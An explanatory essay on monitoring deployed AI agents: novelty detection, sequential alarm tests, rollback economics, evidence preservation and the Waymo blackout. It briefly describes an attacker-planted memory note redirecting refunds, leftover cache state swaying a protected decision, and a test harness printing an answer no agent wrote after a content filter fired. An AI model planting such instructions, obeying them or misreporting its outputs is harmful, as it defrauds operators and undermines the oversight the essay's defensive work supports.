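Most people who install a novelty detector want to know when their system is wrong. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that researchers seldom test detectors for this, and instead test whether a detector can pick out images from a different data set, whether or not the classifier classifies those images correctly.

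If a classifier that tells apes from bears correctly labels an ape of a breed missing from its training data, the usual test may still reward a novelty detector for rejecting the picture. The test also rewards the detector for accepting a picture of a familiar bear that the classifier mislabels.

Jaeger and colleagues measured failures instead. They ranked images by each score, discarded the most suspicious ones and calculated the classifier's error rate on the rest, averaged over all possible cut-offs. These are the results for one image network, a vision transformer, on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs:

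| Test images | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds as in training | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unfamiliar varieties of familiar kinds | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Blurred or otherwise corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New kinds of object from a similar data set | 23.8% | 21.9% |

The distance score did better only on new kinds of object, which the classifier cannot label correctly. Across all the data sets, none of the more elaborate methods beat highest class probability over a realistic range of conditions. A support agent probably meets new varieties of familiar things more often than new kinds, such as a new phrasing of an old question. On new varieties, highest class probability left fewer than half as many errors as distance did.

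The simple score works less well at low numerical precision, but this is easy to fix. Confident classifiers give many inputs a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the detector can no longer rank those inputs. On one data set, the chance that a wrong answer got a lower score than a right one was 94.9% with 64-bit numbers, 85.9% with the usual 32-bit numbers and 69.3% with 16-bit numbers. A company that stores its logs at low precision to save disk space could make its detector much less useful.

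*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the standard scores do not measure novelty. Highest class probability measures whether the model is unsure which familiar label to choose. Distance-based scores measure whether an input has unusual features, but a classifier learns only the features it needs to separate its own categories. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The training task did not require the network to tell dogs from cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 54%.

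A detector that relies on a classifier's uncertainty can flag familiar inputs and miss novel ones. Many ordinary photographs contain several objects, so the classifier is rightly unsure which one to name, and the detector flags a familiar picture. The classifier can also label a novel image confidently, so the detector misses it. In tests on 14 image models, detectors using logit-based scores let through more than 60% of novel images on average, at thresholds that let through 95% of familiar ones.

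The same happened with a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 96.3% of the time on familiar data, but over 90% of the examples from two other data sets passed as familiar. One of these, SNLI, poses the same task with the same three possible answers, so the model may well have answered many of its examples correctly. If so, leaving those examples unflagged would have been the right decision in use, even though a novelty test counts it as an error.

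Li and colleagues also examine the usual remedies. Models disagree less with one another as they train on more data of the familiar kind, even though novel inputs remain just as novel. Training a model to be unsure about a set of sample outliers helps if later novel inputs resemble them, but in one experiment it lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. Larger models do better, but even in the largest one they tested, the features of some novel images were indistinguishable from those of familiar ones.

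*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) partly answers this criticism. It finds that no detection score is best everywhere, but that the best ones vary predictably. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use eight measurements of how a trained network arranges its categories to predict a shortlist of suitable scores, without any novel data. The shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible choice than the strongest single score did. This comparison favors the shortlist because it uses only the best score on the list, which an operator would still have to identify. All the tests used image classifiers. The study also supports Jaeger and colleagues on the main point, since simple probability scores were the best at catching wrong answers.

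Some poor results also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose supposedly novel images included a category from the training data. Correcting this raised a detector's AUROC from 33% to 91%. The paper presents the flaw as an additional problem and does not dispute Li and colleagues' argument.

Another approach is to predict errors directly instead of detecting novelty. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) trains a detector on a language model's internal states, using answers already marked right or wrong. With two older seven-billion-parameter models, the detector separated right from wrong answers on one benchmark with an AUROC above 98%, while scores based on word probabilities did no better than guessing. But the researchers tested it on held-out questions from the same data sets they had used for training. Because an error detector also has a training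 distribution, a request that is unfamiliar to the agent may be unfamiliar to the detector too.

### Whether detection is possible in principle

Fang and colleagues showed that, in general, a method cannot learn to detect novel inputs from familiar examples alone, however many it has. If familiar and novel inputs overlap, the same input can be either, and no amount of familiar data is enough to tell which. They also proved that learning can fail when the two do not overlap, because the training examples do not show where the familiar region ends.

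Their positive results hold only under extra conditions, such as when novel images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that no single detector will work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthen one of the impossibility results in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They show that a lack of overlap between familiar and novel inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even with no limit on how many examples the method collects before it stops. Detection does become learnable if every novel input is at least some known distance from all the familiar ones. A detector can then accept any input closer than that distance to a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts a novel input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the number of examples grows.

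The support agent's requests would not satisfy this condition. After the shop shortens its return period, the question about three-week-old shoes is still at distance zero from a familiar one, but its right answer has changed. No method that uses only the input can detect this kind of concept shift.

### Watching the whole deployment

A detector that is too unreliable to judge single requests may still reveal a change across thousands of them that ordinary system monitoring would miss. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, gives the example of a credit model whose owner gradually moves into a new group of customers. The model scores every application on time, so the availability charts show no problem, but its decisions get steadily worse. Shelby recommends monitoring the inputs and the calibration of the outputs, and deciding in advance how much miscalibration counts as a failure of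 the service.

For the support agent, the obvious quantity to watch is the weekly number of flags. At launch it averages 650 and varies by chance by about 25 in either direction. A standard test at the 5% level would raise an alarm whenever the count exceeded about 691.

The trouble is that the company would run this test every week. If nothing changes, each test still has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one in a year is

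1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

The system would raise 2.6 false alarms a year on average, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. Testing at the 0.1% level reduces the chance of a false alarm in a year to about 5%, but it raises the limit to about 726 flags. In the running example, the expected number of flags grows by about 14 a week, so it passes the lower limit in the third week and the higher one in the sixth, which delays the alarm by about three weeks.

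Even the stricter limit works only for a fixed number of tests. If the company starts checking every day, or keeps the agent for a second year, the chance of a false alarm rises again.

### Betting that something has changed

Sequential tests allow any number of checks. One way to understand them is as a series of bets. A bettor starts with $1 and, before each request, bets that flags have become more common. While nothing changes, 6.5% of requests get a flag. Suppose she bets on a rise to 14%. Her money is multiplied by 14/6.5 ≈ 2.15 if the next request gets a flag, and by 86/93.5 ≈ 0.92 if it does not. If the true rate is still 6.5%, the average multiplier is

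0.065 × 2.15 + 0.935 × 0.92 ≈ 1,

so she cannot expect to make money. Statisticians call such a process a martingale. A theorem known as Ville's inequality says that the chance of her money ever reaching c dollars is at most 1/c. If the company raises an alarm at $100, the chance that it ever raises a false one is at most 1%, however often it looks and however long the agent runs.

If the flag rate jumps to 14%, her money grows by about 3.6% per request and reaches $100 after roughly 130 requests. At 10,000 requests a week, that takes just over two hours.

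The strict guarantee makes a late jump slower to detect. Before the jump, the bettor's money typically shrinks by nearly 3% per request, so after a few quiet weeks she has almost nothing left to bet with. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure solves this by adding a new bettor with one dollar at every request and raising an alarm when the bettors' combined money reaches c. It guarantees that the first false alarm takes at least c requests on average, but it no longer limits the chance of ever having one.

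Raising c reduces false alarms but delays detection. With c = 20,000, the support agent could have a false alarm every two weeks. With c = 520,000, it would have about one a year at most, and the company would detect the jump to 14% after roughly 370 requests instead of 280, only an hour and a half later.

Small changes take much longer to detect. If the novelty share rises from 2% to 3%, the flag rate rises only from 6.5% to 7.25%, and each request provides about one-eightieth as much evidence as with the larger change. A single bettor who guessed the size of this change correctly would need about 10,300 requests to reach $100, which would take a week instead of two hours.

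### Ranks in place of flags

These bets rely on knowing the normal flag rate exactly. Conformal test martingales avoid this by comparing each new case with the earlier ones. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *WATCH*. The company gives each case a strangeness score and works out what share of all the cases so far, including the new one, are stranger than the new one:

p = (number of stranger cases + u × number of ties) ÷ number of cases,

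where u is a random number between 0 and 1 and the new case counts as a tie with itself. If the order of the cases carries no information, a condition called exchangeability, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The bettor multiplies her money by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1 she is betting on strange cases, so a p of 0.03 multiplies her money by 1.47 and a p of 0.90 multiplies it by 0.60.

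Pan and colleagues warn that data from live systems often break exchangeability. Support requests vary by day of the week, and one faulty delivery can lead to a hundred similar complaints within an hour. The 1% limit on false alarms would then no longer hold, and the system might raise an alarm simply because it is Monday. The company could compare each Monday with earlier Mondays and count a burst of near-identical messages as one case.

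### Alarms only for harmful change

A test of this kind detects any change, so it would raise an alarm over a wave of new questions even if the agent answered them perfectly. In 2021, Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas proposed tracking the model's errors directly and raising an alarm only if they exceed a level the operator has agreed to tolerate.

The drawback is that somebody has to grade the answers. Suppose the company tolerates a failure rate of 1.5% and the true rate jumps to 2.08%. A bettor who wagers on graded answers needs about 4,500 of them to reach the $100 that triggers the alarm. If staff grade 200 a week, that takes about five months. The flag count changes within hours of the same event, but it cannot show that the event did any harm.

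WATCH is meant to ignore harmless changes without such long delays. It measures how strange a case is by how far the model's prediction was from the true answer, and it corrects for a changed mix of inputs by weighting the old cases. In the running example, novel requests rose from 2% to 12% of the total, so each old novel case would count six times and each old familiar case 0.9 times. If the model's errors on each kind of input are the same as before, the weighted ranks look normal and WATCH raises no alarm.

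A second martingale looks at the inputs alone, and the two together suggest what has happened. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. If a hospital starts to admit more young adults, who are common in the training data and easy to predict, only the input test reacts. If it admits patients much older than any in the training data, both tests react, because there are no old cases to reweight. If a new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children, the inputs look normal and only the main test reacts, which points to concept shift. (A server fault that made predictions worse would produce the same pattern, so the diagnosis is a starting point.)

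In one trial, researchers used records from a survey of medical spending and changed the mix of patients after the 500th case without making the model's predictions less reliable. The ordinary conformal test raised an unnecessary alarm, but WATCH did not. On photographs, a slight change in brightness set off the ordinary test but not WATCH, which raised an alarm only when the change was severe and affected most of the images.

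They also measured how many cases each method needed to detect a harmful concept shift:

| Data | WATCH, at most 1% chance of ever having a false alarm | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same limit | WATCH, 20,000 cases between false alarms | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

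WATCH was three to five times as fast under the strict guarantee. Under the looser guarantee, its lead was small on the medical spending data and disappeared on the bicycle rental data. WATCH was no faster than an ordinary conformal test, so its advantage over that test is avoiding needless alarms.

Every figure in the table assumes that the true answer arrives straight after the prediction. If the support agent's company waits five weeks for complaints, a delay of 116 cases becomes five weeks and a couple of hours. The mathematics also requires that a new case not depend on the order of the cases before it, though it may depend on which cases they were. Prinster and colleagues left this condition out of early versions of their main theorem and have since added it. They say this does not affect their experiments. The condition could matter for a support agent, because an angry reply tends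 to come straight after the wrong answer that caused it.

### Estimating failures without grades

When grades are late, the company can estimate the failure rate from the flags. The detector flags 5% of familiar requests and 80% of novel ones, so

flag rate = 5% + 75% × novelty share.

A flag rate of 14% implies that 12% of requests are novel. With failure rates of 1% on familiar requests and 10% on novel ones, the estimated overall failure rate is 2.08%, which equals the true rate in the running example. The estimate is available the same day and needs no new grading.

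The estimate depends on four numbers that the company measured in the past, and any of them can change. If the detector catches only 40% of the new kinds of request, the flag rate is 10% and the estimated failure rate is 1.6%. If the agent answers questions about the new products as reliably as questions about familiar ones, the estimate is still 2.08% but the true rate is 1.18%. If only the shop's return policy changes, the flag rate stays at 6.5% and the estimate at 1.18%, but the agent actually fails 208 times a week.

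Grading a modest number of requests can correct some of these errors, especially if the company splits the grading between flagged and unflagged requests. A year after launch, the agent fails on about 7.2% of flagged requests and 1.25% of unflagged ones, so if the company graded 300 of each, it would expect about 22 failures among the flagged and 4 among the unflagged. If the agent handled the new products well, it would fail on only about 6 of the flagged requests, and the company would know within days that most of its new flags were harmless. A policy change that affected familiar requests would be harder to detect, because it would raise the expected failures among the unflagged requests only from about 3 to 6.

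## Deciding whether a precautionary rollback is worth it

A precautionary rollback helps only if it removes something that causes failures. The support agent's operator can roll back in several ways, which differ mainly in what they restore.

| Action | What it restores | What it leaves unchanged | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing the agent's context or memory | Empty notes and history | The model, its instructions, outside records and customers' requests | Clutter, old errors and planted instructions in the memory |
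| Restoring an earlier configuration | Earlier instructions, tools, documents or settings | The model, the memory and customers' requests | A bad change to any of those settings |
| Returning to an older model | Earlier weights | The memory, including notes the newer model wrote, and customers' requests | A bad model update |
| Sending flagged requests to a human | Nothing | The whole agent | No underlying cause, but it prevents some failures, including those due to novelty |
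| Stopping the service | Nothing | Everything, including the effects of past actions | No underlying cause, but it prevents further failures by the agent |

A rollback doesn't change the requests a system receives. Suppose an agent's weekly failures have risen from 118 to 208 because customers are asking about new products. If the company clears the agent's memory tonight, it should still expect 208 failures next week, because the same frozen model will receive the same kinds of request. Returning to an older model could increase failures, since its training data end earlier. If 16% of requests were novel to the older model, it would fail 244 times a week even if it handled familiar requests as well as the current model does.

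The same actions can work against other causes. If a new model caused the extra 90 failures, going back to the old one would remove them. If clutter in the memory caused them, clearing the memory would remove them until the clutter built up again.

Sometimes there is no older version to return to. *Your AI Feature Needs a Kill Switch That Isn't a Deploy* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that a provider can change a model's weights without changing its name, so the customer has no change of its own to undo.

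Changing the model can also damage memory that the model maintains. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, agents that searched raw conversations lost no stored facts when another model took over. With one kind of memory that the model rewrites, switching from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the newer Haiku 5.5 lost an additional 64% of stored facts, while the reverse switch lost none. The loss depends on how the incoming model rewrites the notes, so switching to a newer model is not necessarily safer.

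### What a restored agent leaves behind

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deleting part of an agent's conversation does not undo the files the agent wrote or the requests it sent to other systems. An operator who saves the whole system after each step that changes local files can restore those files, but cannot unsend an email.

Deleted text can also still influence the model. To save time, servers often store a model's intermediate calculations on earlier text in a key-value cache. The same paper describes a test on seven families of open models. Calculations left over from an abandoned part of a conversation changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the deleted text.

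A restored agent may also repeat an action. Suppose the support agent pays a refund at 10:00 and the company then restores its state from 9:55. The agent has no record of the refund and may pay it again. Conventional systems recognise a repeated request by a key attached to it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains that this safeguard can fail because a language model writes the request afresh, perhaps in a different form, and a key derived from the original may not match. The company therefore needs to keep a list of completed payments that rollbacks don't alter, and to check it before every payment.

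Wang and colleagues also had Claude read the logs of 95 failed runs by systems of cooperating agents to estimate how often restoring an agent's own state would have saved the task. In 35 runs, going back to just before the first error would have been enough. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agents would have run into it again. In the other four, the error had already spread to state that the agents shared.

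These are judgements based on logs, since nobody reran the tasks, and the researchers had no human ratings of the same question to compare them with. The tasks were questions and programming problems in isolated environments, so the proportions may not apply to an agent that pays refunds.

Remembering a mistake can help an agent avoid repeating it after a rollback. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and working environment together but keeps a memory of earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool that returns it to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong, though the agent would also keep a lesson that was mistaken.

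### Rolling back on a schedule

Engineers worked on the timing of resets long before AI agents existed. *Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) gave its name to the practice of shutting a program down in an orderly way and immediately restarting it in a clean state, preferably when the server is least busy. This suits programs that accumulate errors as they run. The most serious example in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* (Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi) is the Patriot missile's software, in which accumulated errors led to a fatal failure. *Software Aging and Rejuvenation* (Trivedi and Vaidyanathan, 2008) describes an automated method, used in a major commercial server, that times restarts by live measurements rather than a fixed schedule.

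The arithmetic for a fixed schedule comes from machine maintenance. *A Summary of Periodic Replacement with Minimal Repair at Failure* (Nakagawa, 1981) describes a policy that Barlow and Hunter proposed in 1960. The operator renews the machine every T weeks and, if it fails in between, fixes only that failure, leaving the machine's general condition unchanged. For the support agent, this would mean correcting a wrong refund but leaving the memory alone until the next reset.

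Suppose the expected number of failures in the first t weeks after a reset is (t/η)^k. Here η is the time by which the operator expects one failure, and the failure rate rises with time since the reset if k is above 1. If a rollback costs c and a failure costs f, the average cost per week is

[c + f × (T/η)^k] ÷ T.

If T is short, the company pays for many rollbacks. If T is long and k is above 1, it pays for many failures. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the best interval:

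T = η × (c / (f(k − 1)))^(1/k).

With η = 10 weeks, k = 2, c = 1 and f = 25, this is 10 × √(1/25) = 2 weeks. The average cost is then 1 per week, half of it for rollbacks and half for failures. Rolling back every week or every four weeks would raise it to 1.25, so the exact interval matters little.

It matters much more whether k is above 1. The next table keeps the other numbers the same and changes only k.

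| k | Best interval | Weekly cost with a rollback every two weeks | Weekly cost with no rollback for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | None | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | None | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.1 | 4.3 weeks | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 1.5 | 1.9 weeks | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 weeks | 1.0 | 13.0 |

If k is 1, the agent is as likely to fail just after a reset as at any other time, so scheduled rollback only adds cost. If k is below 1, the agent is most likely to fail just after a reset, perhaps because it has lost its notes, and every rollback brings that risky period back. At k = 0.6, resetting every two weeks would quadruple the cost.

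Dohi and colleagues proved a related result for programs that first enter a degraded state and may then crash. If the crash rate in that state is constant or falling, the operator should restart the program as soon as it enters the state or not at all.

The k in this formula has to be estimated from data on failures over time since the last reset. Ord's estimate of about 0.6 for AI agents describes how success varies with task length, so it cannot be used here.

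Failures caused by novelty in the outside world do not affect the best interval between rollbacks. They are equally frequent whether the company reset the agent yesterday or a month ago, so they add the same amount to the weekly cost for every choice of T. If novelty causes all the failures, the company has no reason to schedule rollbacks. The memory leaks that Cotroneo and Cukic measured in model servers are real ageing, but they were so small that monthly restarts would have prevented almost nothing.

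The formula also assumes that every rollback works. Nakagawa considers maintenance that sometimes leaves a machine as it was, because of wrong adjustments, bad parts or damage during the work. If each rollback has a probability q of changing nothing, the best interval for k = 2 is multiplied by √((1 − q)/(1 + q)). With q = 25%, the interval falls from 2 weeks to about 1.5, and the weekly cost rises from 1 to about 1.3.

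Another doubtful assumption is that the failure rate keeps climbing. In one of Nakagawa's examples the rate levels off, and the best maintenance interval then depends heavily on costs. When maintenance costs 5, the best interval is 1.2 units of time if a failure costs 20, but 31.1 if a failure costs 2. An operator with enough recorded failures can avoid assuming a particular failure-rate curve. Hiroshima University's *When should long-running software be restarted?* describes a method that estimates the best schedule directly from observed data.

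### Rolling back on a signal

A fixed schedule ignores what the operator has learned since the last reset. With a detector, complaints or graded samples, the company can instead act when

expected failures avoided × cost per failure > cost of acting.

The number of failures a rollback would prevent depends on what is causing them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that clutter in the agent's memory explains all of its 90 extra weekly failures, and a 70% chance that novelty does. Clearing the memory would then prevent 27 failures a week on average. If each failure costs $40 and losing the notes costs $2,000 once, the rollback would pay for itself in about two weeks. If the chance that clutter is the cause were only 5%, it would take about eleven weeks.

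An alarm from a novelty detector should therefore usually make the company less inclined to clear the memory. If flags have become more common because requests have changed, it is more likely that novelty is causing the failures and less likely that clutter is. The alarm is a better reason to send requests to a human than to clear the memory. Guérin and colleagues argue that monitors should be judged by how many wrong outputs they stop, and the same standard suits any action a monitor triggers.

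*Optimal maintenance for minimal and imperfect repair models* (Gilardoni, 2016) connects triggers with schedules. Its rule is to maintain a system once the current weekly cost of failures reaches the average weekly cost since the last maintenance. With the numbers from the two-week example, this happens after 1.4 weeks if nothing has failed. One failure by then makes the average cost much higher, which delays maintenance until 7.2 weeks.

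The rule delays maintenance after a failure, which seems odd. It does this because it minimises the average of each cycle's weekly cost, so a short cycle counts as much as a long one, and spreading the cost of a failure over more weeks makes its cycle look cheaper. A company that adds up its costs over a year should instead compare the current cost with the long-run average. In the example, that average is 1 per week, and the current cost of failures reaches it at exactly two weeks. The model also takes the failure rate as known. In practice, an early failure would be some evidence that the agent is in worse condition than expected, which would be a reason to act sooner.

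### The price of human review

Sending flagged requests to a human is the only action in the first table that reduces failures due to novelty without stopping the service, although it restores nothing. The effort required depends on how many flagged requests people must review to prevent one failure. If reviewers make no errors, they must review about 31 at launch and 14 a year later.

If a review costs $2, avoiding a failure costs about $62 at launch and $28 a year later. If each failure costs $40, review would lose money at launch but be worthwhile from about week 15, when avoiding a failure takes fewer than 20 reviews. The company should recalculate as the novelty share changes, even if the detector stays the same.

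Whether the company should review more requests depends on how many failures the additional reviews would prevent, not on these averages. Lowering the detector's threshold so that it catches 95% of novel requests would add 1,500 reviews a week. At launch, those reviews would prevent about 18 failures a week, or one for every 85 reviews. A year later, they would prevent about 31, or one for every 48 reviews. If a failure costs $40 and a review costs $2, lowering the threshold would never pay for itself, although the original threshold eventually does.

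Real reviewers make mistakes. If they mishandled 1% of the 650 requests they took over each week at launch, they would cause 6.5 failures while preventing 21. The number of reviews needed to avoid one failure would rise to about 45 at launch and 16 a year later.

Reviewers' time is also limited. At two minutes each, the flagged requests take 22 hours a week to review at launch and 47 hours a week after a year, more than one full-time job. If a faulty product update sent 5,200 novel requests in one week, the detector would flag about 4,400 requests, or 147 hours of work. Avoiding each failure would take only about 11 reviews that week, so review would be most worthwhile when the queue was longest. A company with one reviewer would have to choose which requests to check first, ideally by their likely cost and not only by their novelty score.

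Unlike a rollback, review also gives the company reviewers' answers that show what the new requests are about. The company can use these answers as worked examples or add the missing facts to the agent's documents.

### Lost memory and gaps in service

Clearing an agent's memory removes useful notes along with harmful ones, and some agents did much worse afterward in the first version of AgingBench. The support agent could too. Suppose its extra 90 failures a week all come from poor recall of things customers said long ago. If the company clears the memory, the agent will also fail on the 149 requests a week that depend on such old information and that it still gets right. Weekly failures will rise from 208 to about 357 and stay near that level until customers repeat what they said before.

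Restoring an earlier snapshot would bring back the old facts but lose everything customers have said since. The company could instead restore only the damaged notes, if it knows which ones they are. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents with lasting memory and describes rollback as the rarest capability. It argues that outside actions should remain traceable to the stored records that authorised them. The operator has to log these links when the actions happen, because reconstructing them later will be difficult.

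An old snapshot can also contain things the company has since removed on purpose, such as a customer's data or a permission. The company has to remove them again before redeploying the restored agent.

Stopping the service has a more obvious drawback. If the support agent were offline for a week, people would have to answer 10,000 requests. At five minutes each, that is 833 hours of work, or a week's work for about 21 full-time staff.

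For other systems the consequences could be far worse. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) warn in *Deployment corrections* that shutting down the most capable AI models could lead to loss of life in some industries that depend on them. They advise developers to agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers in advance, whether an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators. They also want contracts to allow for emergency withdrawals, because a guarantee of continuous service can push a company to restore a dangerous model too soon.

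Narrower actions are often much less disruptive. O'Brien and colleagues list many, including limits on the number of requests, shorter contexts, regular session resets and restrictions on which tools a model may use. If the support agent's worst failures involve refunds, the company can suspend refunds and let the agent keep answering questions.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

The case for acting early is strongest when the harm would be irreversible. Suppose staff find a strange note in the agent's memory and think there is a 10% chance that an attacker planted it to redirect refunds. They need a day to investigate. If the note is an attack and refunds continue, the company will lose $50,000 that day. Suspending refunds would cost $3,000.

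Waiting costs an average of $5,000 (10% × $50,000), so the company should suspend refunds first and investigate afterwards. If its bank could recover 80% of the stolen money, waiting would cost an average of only $1,000, and the company should investigate first, even though an attack would be just as likely.

An operator can sometimes make actions reversible by delaying them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a system that queued external actions for checking before carrying them out, which reduced irreversible mistakes. If the support agent's refunds waited an hour before payment, the company would have an hour to investigate an alarm without risking much money.

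The case for waiting before a rollback is based on the risk of false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues warn that staff who get frequent false alerts learn to treat every alert as probably false, and that if the response is automatic, the company withdraws a working model unnecessarily. A more sensitive alarm can therefore offer less protection. If an alarm catches 90% of real problems but staff have learned to ignore half of its warnings, they will act on only 45% of those problems. With a less sensitive alarm that catches 70% and that staff always believe, they would act on 70%.

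The company does not need to use one threshold for every response. If an action would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of the action divided by the loss. For a possible loss of $50,000, the thresholds would be:

| Action for one day | Cost | Probability of harm that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| A human approves every refund | $500 | 1% |
| The company suspends refunds | $3,000 | 6% |
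| The company stops the agent | $20,000 | 40% |

O'Brien and colleagues also recommend a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for shutdown, though they don't do the arithmetic. The thresholds depend on the size of the possible loss as well. If it were $500,000, a 4% chance of losing it would be enough to justify stopping the agent.

Some rollback decisions cannot wait for a person. *Statement 36* of the Australian government's guidance for its agencies recommends automatic rollback to the last stable version after critical failures that an agency has defined in advance, and human analysis of all other failures. Automatic rollback is sensible protection against a bad update. But if novelty caused the failures, the last stable version may have been stable only because it was receiving different requests. Rolling back would then interrupt the service without fixing anything, and it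 would be better to automatically queue requests for a person or suspend the affected function.

O'Brien and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance who may order a rollback, including when senior managers are asleep. They mention the cord on Toyota's production lines, which any worker can pull to halt the line. For the support agent, a company might let anyone on the support team suspend refunds but require a manager's approval to clear the memory, because only clearing the memory destroys information.

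### Saving the evidence before a rollback

A rollback can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Once the company has cleared the agent's memory, it can no longer compare the long-running copy with a fresh one or find out which notes caused the problem. If the cause is still there, the problem may return.

In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the log contained evidence, before the task failed, that contradicted the error, but the agents used that evidence in only seven runs.

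In 26 of 58 runs of one system, Magentic-One, a model provider's content filter stopped the agent that was coordinating the others. In 25 of these, the test program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The public data set lists an agent other than the coordinator as the cause of 21 of those 25 failures. To see what had happened, an investigator would need the error logs from the surrounding software as well as the saved conversation.

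Wang and colleagues divide the state of an agent system into six kinds, which can serve as a checklist for what to save:

| Kind of state | What the support agent's operator should save |
|---|---|
| Model and computing | Model version, settings, server logs and error messages |
| Task and knowledge | Conversations, plans and memory notes, with the time of each |
| Tools and interfaces | Tool versions, the requests the agent sent and the raw responses |
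| Environment | Files, order records and a list of completed payments and messages |
| Coordination | Messages, assignments and memory shared with other agents |
| Human control | Approvals, permissions and changes to the rules |

The company should first suspend the agent's outside actions and stop it writing to its memory, which limits the harm and keeps the evidence from changing. The company can then copy the agent's state somewhere the agent cannot alter it. Before clearing anything, someone should load the copy into an isolated environment and repeat a few of the requests that failed. If the agent handles all of them correctly, the copy may be incomplete. The copy will contain customers' data, so the company should limit who can open it and decide when to delete it.

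If the harm is mild enough to tolerate for another week, the company can learn more by rolling back only part of the service. Suppose each customer's notes are separate, and the company clears them for a random half of its customers. Each half sends about 5,000 requests a week. If accumulated state caused the whole rise, the company should see about 59 failures among customers whose notes it cleared and 104 among the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. If novelty caused the rise, it should see about 104 in each half, and it will have lost only half of the notes.

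## Rollbacks and withdrawals in practice

Operators seldom have time for an experiment like that when a system is failing in public. In the best-documented cases, they suspended a service, switched off an alert or restored an earlier model, and looked for the cause afterwards.

### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's statement on the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but at some of them a car requested confirmation from a remote assistant before going. Although a single dark signal was familiar, the cars had not faced a whole district of them with hundreds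 of cars on the road.

Two filings with California's utilities regulator, one by Waymo (2026) and the other SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), give the order of events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
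| 15:00 | Waymo starts to call cars back because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation begin to far exceed the usual number |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

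Waymo's staff could see the surge in requests, but the city's emergency dispatchers had to report individual cars by telephone. They called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly.

Waymo still had cars on the streets after it suspended rides. A company can stop a chatbot in seconds, but a taxi taken out of service has to go somewhere. The city's busiest two hours came after the suspension. Immobilised cars blocked city transit vehicles in at least seven places and delayed one by 41 minutes. Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

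Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo's 829 cars in the area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself, which leaves at most 64 cases in which somebody had to fetch it. (The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing stops with cars.)

The backlog shows that when a system depends on human help, the failure rate on novel inputs can rise simply because there are more of them. The formula for the support agent leaves this out, since it gives every novel request a 10% chance of failure however many arrive. Suppose Waymo's assistants could answer 20 requests a minute. If 18 arrived each minute, cars would wait only briefly. If 25 arrived, the backlog would grow by five a minute, and after 55 minutes the next car would be behind 275 others and wait almost 14 minutes.

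Smith, a legal scholar, raised this possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* before Waymo had explained what happened, and labeled it speculation. Smith added that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests could make the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. Pictures from that night also showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so some stops probably caused others.

The rise in the failure rate is hard to estimate. Waymo treats its usual number of stops as confidential, and the 1,593 stops include ordinary ones, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle. The city found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Neither count adjusts for how much the cars drove, and the city believes many incidents went unrecorded because its staff were too busy.

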